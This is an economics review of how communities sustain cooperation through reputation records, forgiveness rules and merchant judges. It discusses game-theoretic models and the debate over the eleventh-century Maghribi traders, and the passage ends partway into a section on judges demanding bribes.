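Clark and colleagues (2019) use an even simpler record, a count of each player's recorded defections. Players are in good standing while their count is below a threshold K, and two players cooperate only if both are in good standing. If K is too low, nearly everyone soon loses good standing because of errors. If it is too high, people with clean records can defect several times without penalty.

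This rule works only if g < ℓ/(1 + ℓ), and even with long lives and little noise it can keep at most a share ℓ/(1 + ℓ) of players cooperating. The limit comes from players one mark short of the threshold. If a share μ of the population is in good standing, such a player earns μ per meeting until she next has to punish someone, for an expected total of μ/(1 − μ). She will punish only if this total is less than ℓ. With g = 0.5 and ℓ = 2.5, the maximum share is 71%. The more elaborate first-order strategies in the 2021 paper approach 100% with the same payoffs, because they use the timing of defections as well as their number.

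| Result | What partners see | Main assumptions | Cooperation possible if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takahashi, strict | All past actions | No noise | g < ℓ |
| Takahashi, indifferent | All past actions | Exact indifference, free records | Any g and ℓ |
| Heller and Mohlin | Two or more sampled actions | A few committed players | g < ℓ |
| Clark and colleagues, 2019 | Number of defections | Rare errors, long lives | g < ℓ/(1 + ℓ) |
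| Clark and colleagues, 2021, first-order | All past actions | Rare errors, long lives | g < ℓ, and either g < 1 or ℓ > g + g² |
| Clark and colleagues, 2021, second-order | Both sides' past actions | Rare errors, long lives | Any g and ℓ |

### Image scoring and standing

Biologists had a similar argument about indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. In their usual model, a donor decides whether to give up c so that a recipient gains a larger benefit b. In 1998, Nowak and Sigmund proposed image scoring, in which a donor's score rises with each gift and falls with each refusal, and people help those with good scores. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* recounts that later studies found cooperation under this rule unstable once people make errors. A donor who refuses someone with a bad score lowers her own score, as Carol did.

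Under the standing rule, which Sugden had proposed earlier, refusing a person in bad standing does no harm to the donor's own standing. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* lists simple standing among three main norms that take the recipient's reputation into account, along with stern judging and shunning. They agree that helping a good person is good and refusing one is bad, but differ about bad recipients:

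| Norm | Donor helps a bad person | Donor refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for norms that sustain cooperation despite errors and found eight, now known as the "leading eight". The review *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* reports that standing did better than scoring in most of the cases they analysed.

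The two fields use "second-order" differently. For biologists it covers the recipient's reputation, which Clark and colleagues would class as interdependent information. The biologists also chose the donation game, which has g = ℓ if both people can give. In this borderline case, no first-order record gives anyone a strict reason to cooperate. Image scoring is therefore weak partly because of the game, and first-order records can do better where g < ℓ.

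### Do people use the context?

In 2001 Milinski and co-authors tested whether people follow scoring or standing. According to the same review, earlier experiments had fitted both rules, so they secretly instructed one player in each group never to give. Refusing to help this player was justified under standing but lowered a donor's score under scoring. The participants' behaviour fitted scoring better, even though standing does better in theory.

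*Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified* reports a milder reaction, in which people tended neither to approve nor to disapprove of someone who refused to help a bad person. This neutrality may be enough to protect punishers' good reputations. But it doesn't reward them, so a punisher who has to give up something valuable would still need another motive.

Information about past play may not improve cooperation by itself. Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021) reported this in *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation*, after running a paid experiment on the prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. Their estimates suggest that some participants always defected. In Duffy and Ochs's experiment, seeing a partner's last action also made no significant difference, but g and ℓ were equal, which is the borderline case where a first-order record is least likely to work.

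## How much cooperation survives mistakes, and at what stakes?

Clark and colleagues' results for different kinds of record assume that errors are very rare. In practice, honest deals often go wrong, as when a ship sinks or a consultant's sensible advice turns out badly. In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024) work out how much cooperation a large community can sustain when such failures are common, and compare it with what two permanent partners can sustain.

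### Honest deals that fail

Players face random partners in the prisoner's dilemma and survive each period with probability γ, as in Clark and colleagues' 2021 model. If both partners cooperate, their deal succeeds with probability p < 1. If either defects, it fails. Players see a partner's past successes and failures but not who caused the failures, so a failure on Carol's record may mean that she cheated, her partner cheated, or they were unlucky.

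Mutual cooperation still pays 1 on average, whatever the value of p. The noise does harm only by making honest players look like cheats.

Cooperating with a defector brings a loss and can't produce a success, so players always defect against a partner they expect to defect. This rules out the atonement in Dal Bó's rule, where an offender cooperates and takes the loss while the partner gains, so punishment here leaves both partners with nothing.

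Fudenberg and Wolitzky consider only coordination-proof equilibria. Suppose a community's rules tell two people to defect against each other, but both would be better off cooperating, and neither would want to defect if the other cooperated. They could then agree to cooperate instead. An equilibrium is coordination-proof if no pair ever has this opportunity. Clark and colleagues liken this to renegotiation-proofness, a similar condition for long-term partners.

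Under this restriction, the population divides into players in good standing, who cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else, and players in bad standing, who always defect.

The best rule for assigning standing is a milder form of Kandori's contagion, which Fudenberg and Wolitzky call tolerant contagion. Newcomers start in good standing and keep it after every success. After a failure, they lose it permanently with probability φ. One can think of φ as the chance that a failure turns into a dispute, with the community remembering who has been in one. If players live long enough, no other coordination-proof equilibrium gives higher average payoffs.

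People also show some tolerance in the laboratory. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* reports an experiment on the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which random errors sometimes changed the players' intended actions. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, the successful strategies did not retaliate after a first defection, and many tried to return to cooperation after punishing.

### What the punishments cost

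A player who cheats an honest partner gains g and raises the chance of failure by p, from 1 − p to 1. To deter cheating, each failure must therefore reduce a player's expected future payoffs by at least g/p. Honest players suffer the same loss when their deals fail.

Let μ be the share of players in good standing. One of them succeeds only if she meets another and their deal works, so she fails with probability 1 − pμ. She earns μ per period on average, but her failures cost her (1 − pμ)g/p in future payoffs. What remains must equal the average payoff in the population, because every newcomer starts in good standing and can expect an average life. That average is μ², the share of meetings in which both players are in good standing. So

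μ − (1 − pμ)g/p = μ².

The larger solution gives the highest possible share in good standing:

μ = (1 + g)/2 + √(((1 + g)/2)² − g/p).

If g is below 1 and p is at least 4g/(1 + g)², welfare (the average payoff) is at most μ². Otherwise, no cooperation is possible. With g = 0.5, p must be at least 8/9, so cooperation is impossible if more than one honest deal in nine fails.

The table compares this bound with the corresponding figure for a fixed pair:

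| Chance that an honest deal succeeds (p) | Community, g = 0.1 | Fixed pair, g = 0.1 | Community, g = 0.4 | Fixed pair, g = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.90 |

When the temptation is small, the community copes well even if one honest deal in five fails. When the temptation is larger, at g = 0.4, welfare declines much faster. It is still 0.49 when p is about 0.82, but at lower values of p no share of players in good standing satisfies the equation, and welfare drops to zero.

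Longer lives don't raise the bound. When players live longer, the community can punish a smaller share of failures, but each player who loses good standing loses more. With g = 0.4 and p = 0.85, the best equilibrium requires a γ of only about 0.4. If γ is 0.99, the players lose their standing after about one failure in 150, yet 16% of the population is in bad standing at any time. In the folk theorem, by contrast, enough patience makes nearly full cooperation possible.

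### How innocent players get drawn in

A fixed pair can use a similar rule, under which each failure has some chance of ending cooperation for good. Each failure must again cause an expected loss of g/p, but an honest pair fails only with probability 1 − p. Its welfare is therefore at most 1 − g(1 − p)/p.

Players in the community fail more often than an honest pair because they also meet people in bad standing. With g = 0.4 and p = 0.85, a player in good standing fails in 29% of her meetings, compared with 15% for an honest pair. More than half of her failures come from meeting someone in bad standing, compared with 12% when g = 0.1. Carol can lose her standing by meeting Ann, even if Carol has never cheated or had an unlucky deal.

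A fuller record might protect Carol by showing her later partners that Ann was already in bad standing, so that they could disregard that failure. Fudenberg and Wolitzky think such records might reduce contagion when noise is substantial, but they leave the question open.

Welfare is provably always lower in the community than in a fixed pair, and it falls faster as noise or the defection gain g rises. The two differ even more in how large a defection gain they can withstand. With p = 0.95, no community can sustain cooperation if g is above 0.63, while a sufficiently patient pair can do so up to a g of 19.

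However, the pair in this comparison meets every period. Bilateral punishment is much weaker when partners seldom meet, as with the earlier traders who met every 40 periods. A noisy shared record may still be the best option for people who rarely deal with the same partner twice.

### Why small stakes suit a community

In this model, a community is worth having only if it offers some other advantage. Fudenberg and Wolitzky suggest that dealing with many people may be more productive, for instance because it allows specialisation. With p = 0.85, community dealings would have to produce about 2% more than a fixed partnership to offset the extra punishment if g = 0.1, and 32% more if g = 0.4.

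The low-stakes result also requires the temptation to cheat to grow faster than the benefits of cooperation as the stakes rise, as it does in Ali and Miller's effort game. If both partners exert effort a, each earns a, and a partner who shirks instead gains an extra a². The gain from shirking relative to the benefit of cooperation, g, is therefore a²/a = a, so doubling the effort doubles g.

If p is 0.85 at every level of effort, the two welfare formulas imply that a community does best with an effort of about 0.39 and earns an average payoff of 0.28. A sufficiently patient pair does best with an effort of 2.8 and earns 1.4. The community would do better to keep its dealings small, even though larger ones would be worth more if nobody cheated.

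Fudenberg and Wolitzky connect this result to the idea that weak social ties are valuable for advice, job recommendations and the like. They know of no direct evidence that temptation rises faster than benefits as the stakes grow, although economists often assume it does. The assumption seems reasonable for a merchant entrusted with an unusually large cargo, but it need not hold everywhere. If temptation and benefits grow in proportion, g stays the same and the model gives no reason to prefer small deals.

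### Can forgiveness close the gap?

The community's disadvantage also depends on requiring coordination-proofness. Fudenberg and Wolitzky describe another rule, under which partners cooperate unless both are in bad standing, and a success gives a player in bad standing some chance of regaining good standing. Innocent players do not suffer for meeting an offender under this rule. If g is small enough and lives are long enough, the community does as well as a fixed pair.

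But the rule requires two offenders who meet to defect against each other, and both would gain by cooperating instead. If offenders regularly cooperated, bad standing would carry no penalty and the rule would stop deterring cheats. Nothing obvious would prevent them, so the restriction seems reasonable for people who can talk before they deal.

Some evolutionary models are more favourable to community enforcement. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) compares players who rely on their own experience with players who also use what they see of others' dealings. Both kinds cooperate with someone whose last relevant action was cooperative, and sometimes forgive a defection. In one example, each of 50 players can give up 1 point so that a partner gains 1.8.

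In this example, players who rely on personal experience can sustain cooperation only if two partners have at least a 56% chance of meeting again. If players also use observations of others, the required chance falls to 4% when they misread 10% of those observations and 18% when they misread 20%. When they misread 25%, cooperation based on these observations is impossible. But if players misread their own partners as often as they misread others, using everyone's experience works whenever personal experience alone does.

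This seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Wolitzky, in whose model communities do worse than pairs at the same level of noise. But Schmid and colleagues' thresholds show whether cooperation can be an equilibrium, not how much welfare is left after mistaken punishments. Their strategies also forgive at exactly the rate that makes players indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so small differences in preferences could break the equilibrium, as in Takahashi's model. *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* (Hübner, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to every two-player social dilemma, again by making players indifferent.

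### When players can refuse, or only one side can cheat

Refusing to deal does less damage than defecting. Suppose players can avoid a partner, which gives both a payoff of zero, and the record does not count this as a failure. Carol can then turn Ann away without risking her own standing. She can lose it only through her own unlucky deals, so the share of players in good standing can be as high as the fixed pair's welfare. But both partners must be in good standing to trade, so the community's welfare is the square of that share.

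Contagion also disappears if only one side can cheat, and according to Fudenberg and Wolitzky, a community can then be as efficient as a fixed partnership. The reason is clearest in lending, where a lender who turns away a defaulter has no standing to lose and a borrower in good standing can deal with any lender, so only the borrower's record can prevent a loan. *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2019) studies such a case in a large society that keeps records of past defaults only for a limited time.

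The table applies these results to the earlier example with g = 0.4:

| Arrangement | Highest welfare, p = 0.85 | Highest welfare, p = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Community, both sides can cheat, no refusal | 0.70 | 0 |
| Community, both sides can cheat, refusal allowed | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Community, only one side can cheat | Up to 0.93 | Up to 0.90 |
| Fixed pair | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Most of the loss in the first row therefore comes from forcing honest players into deals with people they distrust. Merchants can usually decline a deal, so the first row probably overstates their losses. The low-stakes result is also weaker when players can refuse deals or when only one side can cheat. In the first case, cooperation can survive even when g is above 1, and in the second, the community need not be at a disadvantage.

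Mistakes still reduce efficiency when only sellers can cheat. *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* studies markets where buyers observe sellers' effort imperfectly, and finds that even the best reputation system is less efficient than trade would be if sellers could commit to full cooperation.

When only one side can cheat, victims also have no reason to keep quiet. In the market that Ali and Miller model, a buyer who pays first cannot cheat after the seller delivers, so the seller doesn't trust him less if he knows about other cheats. Buyers can then name cheats without losing anything, and excluding cheats supports as much trade as it would if every honest trader had to tell the truth.

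## Did the Maghribi traders punish cheats collectively?

The best-known historical example of community enforcement is that of the Maghribi traders in the eleventh-century Mediterranean. They were Jewish merchants from the Muslim West, mainly North Africa and Sicily, who dealt in flax, copper, olive oil, textiles and wax. They relied heavily on overseas agents. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) could ship flax to Palermo and have another trader sell it there, which saved him a voyage of 13 to 50 days and let him do business in several ports at once.

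But the agent could steal from him. *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2008) gives the example of an agent who reports a lower price than he received and keeps the difference. Prices moved, pirates took cargoes and news was slow, so a merchant could seldom tell from a bad result whether his agent had cheated him. Economists call this the agency problem. Only the agent can cheat here, and in the models above, community enforcement works best when only one side can cheat.

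Most agents worked under an arrangement called *suhba*, or formal friendship, in which traders did each other favours of equal value instead of paying a wage or commission. Neither side could sue over poor work. According to Bernstein's *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (2019), a prominent trader might repay two weeks of flax-buying with a short letter of introduction.

In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economist Avner Greif proposed that the traders kept agents honest through what he called a coalition, whose merchants employed only members as agents and never employed an agent who had cheated a member. If a known cheat traded on his own account, his agents could cheat him without being counted as cheats. The World Bank opened its *World Development Report 2002* with this explanation, and economists still cite it as proof that trade can flourish without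 courts, but several historians think it is wrong.

### What survived in the storeroom

Nearly all the evidence comes from the Cairo Geniza, a room in a Fustat synagogue where people left old papers that might contain the name of God, along with business letters, accounts and contracts. The historian Moshe Gil published every document he knew of that concerned a known trader. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, counts 818 of these, mostly letters between merchants and agents, but also 55 accounts and 26 court documents.

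Bernstein reports that 85% of the letters in the collection went to two leading Fustat merchants, Ibn Awkal and Nahray ben Nissim, or to Fustat traders who dealt with them directly. None of the letters Ibn Awkal sent survive. Historians are therefore mostly reading letters from agents to the people best able to ruin them, and those agents had the strongest reasons to behave. Dealings between small merchants in places such as Palermo and Tunisia hardly appear.

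Records of lawsuits may also be missing from the Geniza. Edwards and Ogilvie argued in 2012 that Muslim courts kept their records in Arabic script, and that people had less reason to put these in the Geniza. Greif answers that many Arabic papers survive there anyway, including 159 legal documents in one published collection, and that Jewish courts, which wrote in Hebrew characters, still heard most civil cases. His answer weakens the objection but doesn't refute it. Either gap, if it exists, would make private enforcement look stronger than it was.

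### Why refuse an agent who cheated someone else?

Milgrom and colleagues relied on a second layer of threats to make merchants join a boycott. *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif 1993) explains how a boycott could work without that second layer.

In his model, all agents are equally willing to cheat, and a merchant keeps his agent honest by paying him enough that he would rather keep the job than cheat. Suppose an agent who cheats gains 100 dinars once and loses his job, and δ is 0.95 per period. An honest agent has a 20% chance each period of losing his job for an outside reason, such as the merchant's bankruptcy. An unemployed agent with a clean record has a 50% chance each period of finding a new merchant, and earns nothing until he does.

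Let W be the wage and V the value of being an honest agent with a job. Given those odds, being out of work with a clean record is worth 0.952V. So

V = W + 0.95 × (0.8V + 0.2 × 0.952V), which gives V = W/0.059.

If nobody ever hires a cheat, an agent who cheats gets his 100 dinars and nothing afterwards. V must then be at least 100 for him to stay honest, and a wage of about 6 dinars is enough.

Suppose a merchant considers hiring an agent known to have cheated someone else. The agent knows that if he loses this job through bad luck, no one else will hire him. For him, V = W + 0.95 × 0.8V, so V = W/0.24, and the merchant has to pay him 24 dinars to keep him honest.

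If only the victim punishes a cheat, a dismissed cheat finds work as easily as anyone else. Cheating is then worth 100 + 0.95 × 0.952V, so V must be at least 1,050 to deter it, which requires a wage of 62 dinars.

| What traders expect | Wage that keeps a clean agent honest | Wage that keeps a known cheat honest |
|---|---|---|
| No merchant hires a cheat | 6 | 24 |
| Only the victim refuses him | 62 | 62 |

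In the first row, a merchant saves 18 dinars a period by refusing the cheat, even though the cheat never harmed him and has no worse character than anyone else. He therefore joins the boycott without being threatened. In the second row, a cheat costs no more than an honest man, so nobody has a reason to refuse him. Both expectations are self-fulfilling.

The model therefore shows only that a boycott could have sustained itself, and Greif agrees that it takes evidence to decide whether one existed. He thinks a collectivist culture led the Maghribis to expect what the first row describes, while the merchants of Genoa, whom he describes as more individualist, expected what the second row describes and came to depend on courts.

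Bernstein points out that paying agents a premium fits awkwardly with *suhba*. Merchants who exchanged equal favours had no obvious way to pay an agent extra, since any extra service would have obliged him to do more in return. Greif told her that the premium might have taken the form of better service. Harbord's *Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants* (2006) revises the model to include formal friendships and punishments closer to the traders' actual practice. In his version, a cheat can restore relations by paying compensation.

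### The case of Abūn ben Sadaqa

In 1055 Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, wrote to his former partner Hayyim ben Ammar, a leading merchant of Palermo. Hayyim had heard that Abūn had embezzled money from a Maghribi elder, and had told Abūn he was ashamed to receive letters from him. Abūn replied that a friend had a duty to believe in his innocence. He wrote that nobody had been repudiated as he had. When he greeted people, they told him he owed money, and the rumored sum had grown from a hundred gold coins to a thousand.

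Nahray, in Fustat, had stopped answering Abūn, who suspected that Nahray feared being condemned for associating with him. Abūn asked Hayyim to give his regards to each of the Maghribi travellers by name. In another letter he complained that no one in those lands would join him in a trading venture.

For Greif this was community enforcement at work. In his 1989 account, word of the accusation spread and merchants as far away as Sicily cancelled their dealings with Abūn. Edwards and Ogilvie read the same letter as evidence of formal law backed up by gossip. Greif lists their objections and answers each one:

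| Objection | Greif's reply |
|---|---|
| Someone accused Abūn in a court of law | The word is *majlis*, any place where people gather, and not *beit-din*, a Jewish law court |
| The charge was robbing the government | Abūn only feared what would happen if rumours reached the authorities |
| The "elder" may not have been a trader | The letter gives two known traders the same title, and Gil thought the money came from the estate of a Sicilian trader who died in Jerusalem |
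| Gossip merely supplemented formal institutions | The letter is mainly about reputation, and outsiders to the dispute shunned Abūn |
| The rebuke came from Alexandria, 315 miles away, and not from Sicily | Hayyim would hardly have kept the news from his brothers in Sicily |

Greif seems to have the stronger argument in most of these exchanges. But he adds in a footnote that the dead trader was Hayyim's father, whereas Bernstein says that Abūn's conduct had not directly harmed either Hayyim or Nahray. If Greif is right, Hayyim was probably an heir to the missing money, and his coldness looks more like a victim's reaction than a third party's. The stronger evidence of collective punishment is then Nahray's silence and the hostility of people in the street, and we know Nahray's motive only from Abūn's guess.

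The punishment also had limits. According to Jessica Goldberg, a historian Greif quotes on the Geniza merchants, Abūn cleared his name but had little success in keeping or widening his circle of associates. Bernstein finds that he wrote to Nahray again in 1059 and enclosed a letter for Hayyim. He also looked after an ailing relative of Nahray's in Jerusalem. This was not the lifelong boycott of Greif's model, but because Abūn had cleared his name, his case doesn't show how the traders would have treated a proven cheat.

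Other letters show the same fear of wider disgrace. After Ibn Awkal withheld payments to Samhūn ben Da'ud's creditors in Fustat, Samhūn complained from Tunisia that letters condemning him had reached everyone. In Palermo, Khallūf ben Mūsā sold a partner's pepper cheaply, later got a better price for his own, and shared the gain with the partner although the law didn't require it. He was planning to reduce his dealings with this partner, so Greif infers that he was protecting his name with others. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that he wanted an easy end to the partnership, which is also possible.

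Even without the pepper evidence, the letters show that reputation mattered to these traders and that an accusation could damage a man's dealings with people he had not cheated.

### How much of the group joined in?

Edwards and Ogilvie argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. Goldberg went further in her 2012 book, which Bernstein quotes. She found no sign that the merchants ever excluded a full-fledged member of their community, or had the power to. Nobody in this dispute has since produced a case of such an exclusion.

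Dealings with outsiders are weaker evidence against Greif. Edwards and Ogilvie list many partnerships between Maghribis and Muslims, and argue that merchants who relied on a closed group could not have enforced these agreements. In Greif's model, though, merchants can hire outsiders but have to pay them more, because an outsider can't expect later work from other members and so has less to lose by cheating. We would therefore expect merchants to use a few outsiders, when the profit justifies the higher pay. In his critics' references, Greif finds between six and ten Muslim agents or partners, compared with at least 550 Maghribi ones, so Muslims made up under 2%. In Genoa, by contrast, non-Genoese handled at least 18% of the value sent abroad through agents from 1155 to 1164.

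One figure counts people and the other money, but the gap is large enough to show that the Maghribis mostly chose agents from among themselves. It doesn't show why, since people who share a language and a synagogue would tend to do that anyway. Greif also found that 71% of Maghribi traders acted both as merchants and as agents, against 21% in Genoa. He had predicted this because a merchant who cheats puts his own trade at risk. But traders who exchange favours will all end up in both roles whatever keeps them honest, so this comparison doesn't show what kept the Maghribis honest.

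Greif's claim has also become looser, which makes it easier to defend but harder to test. In 1989 he defined the coalition as merchants who employed only other members and never employed a cheat. In 2012 he rejected the idea of an exclusive coalition, said he had never held it, and left open whether the relevant group was all the Maghribis, some of them, or Arab Jewish traders more generally. He has since told Bernstein that a complete boycott would not have been necessary.

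Edwards and Ogilvie doubt that word of a cheat could have reached every trader. News could take months or even years to cross the Mediterranean, and two brothers in Algeria once wrote to a third brother in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Much of the news that did arrive was rumour, which the accused denied. Greif's account of actual practice also implies that an accuser could hope for compensation, which would have given him a reason to lie. Greif replies that merchants did not need to hear of every offence, as long as they could find out about an agent before hiring him.

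Bernstein explains how he might have done so. Drawing on about 200 letters available in English, she describes the traders as a small-world network, with dense ties inside each port and a few strong ties between ports. Suppose each of three ports has 100 traders who all know one another. Linking every pair of traders in different ports would take 30,000 correspondences. If one prominent merchant in each port writes to the other two, three correspondences are enough, and any trader's inquiry can reach any other trader in at most three steps.

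Ibn Awkal and later Nahray, both traders in Fustat, dealt with the Taherti family in Tunisia and had contacts in Sicily. In each major port, an established local trader served as the merchants' representative. He stored goods, ran auctions and handled the mail, so he could see who had stopped writing to whom. Large merchants kept several agents in the same port and checked their reports against one another. Where the post didn't run, more than half of the transactions described in the letters led to a complaint or a loss. Remote places may have been riskier for other reasons, but this is the pattern we would expect if information discouraged agents from cheating.

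This enforcement was unequal. All five letters at the centre of the dispute involve sanctions, feared or actual, from large or well-connected merchants. Smaller traders had little power over such merchants. They complained to Ibn Awkal and Nahray about unanswered letters and neglected goods, but they usually suggested an excuse for the neglect, and they said they wanted to keep doing business. Powerful families also tolerated a lot from each other. The Tahertis once melted down silver that Ibn Awkal had sent them to forward for sale in Spain, but the two houses kept trading for at least four more years.

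Bernstein concedes that the surviving papers can't prove her account, and that reputation may have worked less well outside the circle whose letters survive. The papers support a narrower claim than punishment by the whole group, which is that a well-connected merchant could make an agent lose business elsewhere by spreading word about him. This gave the merchant's own agents a strong reason to be careful.

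Much of the talk in the letters may not have been about cheating. Goldberg analysed a 15% sample of some 900 documents. *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (Greif, 2008) reports her finding that traders wrote far more about whom to choose as an agent (adverse selection) than about whether an agent would cheat (moral hazard). She also found the word *jah*, which refers to a trader's connections and influence, in 4% of documents, and a word for honour in only 1%. A trader's reputation covered how useful he would be as well as how honest he was. In *Making Reputation Work* (2011), Goldberg concludes that much of the criticism of Greif is valid, but that the business community did play a part in enforcement, though a rather different one from the one he proposed.

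### Did reputation replace the courts?

In 2008 Edwards and Ogilvie argued that the Maghribis enforced contracts mainly through the legal system. They cited cases in which traders went to Jewish courts over unpaid loans, appointed representatives to collect debts abroad and had Muslim courts draw up deeds.

Greif responded by counting court documents, and classed 29 of 745 documents in Gil's main collection as such. (He later counted 26 in the larger set of 818, and doesn't explain the difference.) Seventeen of the 29 had nothing to do with trade, and 13 of those concerned the estates of dead traders, which by law had to go to court. Six were contracts. Only three recorded disputes between merchants and agents, and three more might have arisen from such disputes. In Goldberg's sample, discussion of legal action of any kind took up about 1% of the text.

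These numbers show that agency lawsuits were rare, but an effective court might also hear few cases, because people would comply rather than be sued. Greif accepts this. His own theory has the same problem. Edwards and Ogilvie accused him of treating a lack of visible boycotts as proof that the threat worked perfectly, though he denies arguing that way.

The courts' limits are more informative. Courts could not easily check a distant agent's report or find a man who had moved away. One trader, Yahūda ibn Sighmār, formed a partnership in about 1075 with a man who then avoided him for years and sent neither accounts nor money. Yahūda went to court in 1085, after he heard that the man was in Fustat. According to Goldberg's figures, about 75% of agency relations were formal friendships with no legal contract.

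Gil, however, thought that business associations generally rested on a deed drawn up in court. S. D. Goitein, the pioneer of Geniza studies, offers a way to reconcile the two views. Edwards and Ogilvie report his observation that friendships between traders could last a lifetime without a contract, while the same traders often drew up formal partnerships for particular ventures. Courts could then settle who had invested what and how to split the profit, but they could do much less about an agent who hadn't tried hard to get a good price.

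Over time the two sides moved closer, though neither would describe it that way. In the web page *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Greif accuses his critics of holding three different positions: in 2008 that law was the main mechanism, in 2009 that it worked alongside reputation between pairs of traders, and in 2012 that the evidence can't establish its relative importance. By then Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, also accepted that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts. They accused Greif of trying to revive the view that legal enforcement was unimportant. He says that he always acknowledged the courts, and in 2012 he described them as a complement to reputation that made misconduct public and helped to define it.

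Both sides cite Goldberg's work. In her 2005 dissertation, which Greif quotes, she wrote that the merchant community did much of the enforcement, particularly over agents. In a 2012 article, which Bernstein quotes, she described threats to reputation as a very minor addition to market and legal institutions. Later research has not settled the question either. Mark Cohen has studied how merchants' customs influenced the law code that Maimonides compiled in Cairo in the late twelfth century. Informal agency was still widely used at the time, according to *Historical Agency* in the *Jewish Review of Books*. Greif takes Maimonides's efforts to widen the legal options as a sign that courts had not governed these relationships, but the efforts could equally mean that merchants wanted courts to govern them.

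The claim that reputation replaced law is too strong, since traders used courts for estates, debts and partnerships. But the law offered little help with the everyday conduct of unpaid agents, so something else must have kept most of them honest. The fear of losing a valuable partner would have deterred many of them from cheating, even without punishment by the wider community.

Law and reputation are hard to separate in one dispute from about 1040. Ya'qūb ibn Allān, a merchant in Fustat, accused his Tunisian agent, Yahyā al-Majjānī, of keeping the proceeds of a sale. He appealed to the court several times without result, then threatened to make Yahyā's conduct known to Jewish communities in east and west. A power of attorney against Yahyā arrived in Tunisia, and the man who received it showed it to everyone. People turned hostile, and those who owed Yahyā money withheld it. Edwards and Ogilvie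 think that the document concerned a separate debt and that the money belonged to his father's estate, but Greif argues that it was all part of one quarrel. Yahyā wanted a hearing to clear his name. The head of the local Jewish community reassured him that people remembered Ya'qūb making such accusations before.

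## Could merchant judges without police powers enforce contracts?

The court in Fustat had little power over Yahyā al-Majjānī in Tunisia, yet a single legal document turned people there against him. The 1990 model by Milgrom and colleagues relies on a similar combination of law and reputation. Its judge hears disputes, awards damages and records who has not paid, but he can't seize goods or imprison anyone, so the other merchants have to punish those who don't pay. The model was meant to explain the law merchant, particularly at the Champagne fairs. The law merchant was a body of commercial rules that European traders supposedly developed themselves and enforced through their own judges.

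The paper starts with a community that needs no judge, because everyone sees all conduct. As described earlier, a cheat there regains his good standing by letting the next honest merchant cheat him. If α is the payoff from cheating an honest partner and β the victim's loss (1 + g and ℓ in the earlier notation), honest trade is an equilibrium if

δ ≥ max[β/(1 + β), (α − 1)/(1 + β)].

With α = 1.5 and β = 1, the two terms are 0.5 and 0.25, so δ must be at least 0.5.

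### What the judge adds

The judge enters in the paper's other setting, where traders never meet twice and know nothing about each other. Each encounter now has six steps:

1. Each trader may pay Q to ask the judge whether the partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim of cheating may sue at a cost of C, but only if he queried the judge beforehand.
4. The judge, who never makes mistakes, awards damages J to an honest victim.
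5. The loser pays or refuses. Paying costs him f(J), which can be more than J because wealth is expensive to move.
6. The judge permanently records any judgment that remains unpaid.

Traders deal honestly if both have queried and neither has an unpaid judgment. Otherwise both cheat, which amounts to refusing to trade. For this to be an equilibrium, every step must be worth taking. The table works through an example with α = 1.5, β = 1, δ = 0.95, Q = 0.1 and C = 0.2, in which half of any payment is lost in transfer:

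| Decision | Why a trader makes it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Query the judge | Partners cheat anyone who doesn't | He earns 0.9 instead of 0 |
| Trade honestly | Paying damages costs at least what cheating gains: f(J) ≥ α − 1 | J must be at least 0.25 |
| Sue a cheat | Damages cover the cost of suing: J ≥ C | J must be at least 0.2 |
| Pay the judgment | Future trade is worth more: f(J) ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) | J can be at most 8.55 |
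| Boycott a debtor | The debtor will cheat, and cannot sue | He gets 0 instead of −1 |

The judge can therefore set damages anywhere between 0.25 and 8.55.

The rule about queries stops traders from leaving the checking to others, because a trader who skips the check loses his right to sue. Damages give victims a reason to report. They could also encourage false accusations, but the model rules this out by assuming the judge always finds the truth.

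The record contains very little information. A merchant who punishes a debtor gets no mark, so nobody can mistake him for a cheat. According to Almendares (2025), in *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, the original paper's key result is that traders need so little information about each other.

In the example, honest trade requires a δ of only 0.36, compared with 0.5 in the fully informed community, because a debtor who refuses to pay loses all future trade instead of one period's. The system can also work when costs are much higher. In one case from Milgrom and colleagues, a δ of 0.9 is enough even though cheating yields seven times as much as an honest deal, a query costs a third of the honest profit, suing costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost in transfer.

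Since nobody cheats in equilibrium, nobody sues, and Q is the only cost traders bear. That would change if honest deals sometimes failed, as they do in Fudenberg and Wolitzky's model. The system breaks down if f(J) is much larger than J, for instance because traders live far apart and hold most of their wealth in land. Damages large enough to make suing worthwhile would then cost the loser more than his future trade is worth.

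### When the judge wants a bribe

A judge who keeps such a record can also threaten to falsify it. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who demands a bribe from a trader with a clean record, threatening to report a non-existent judgment if the trader refuses. The trader cannot warn anyone else.

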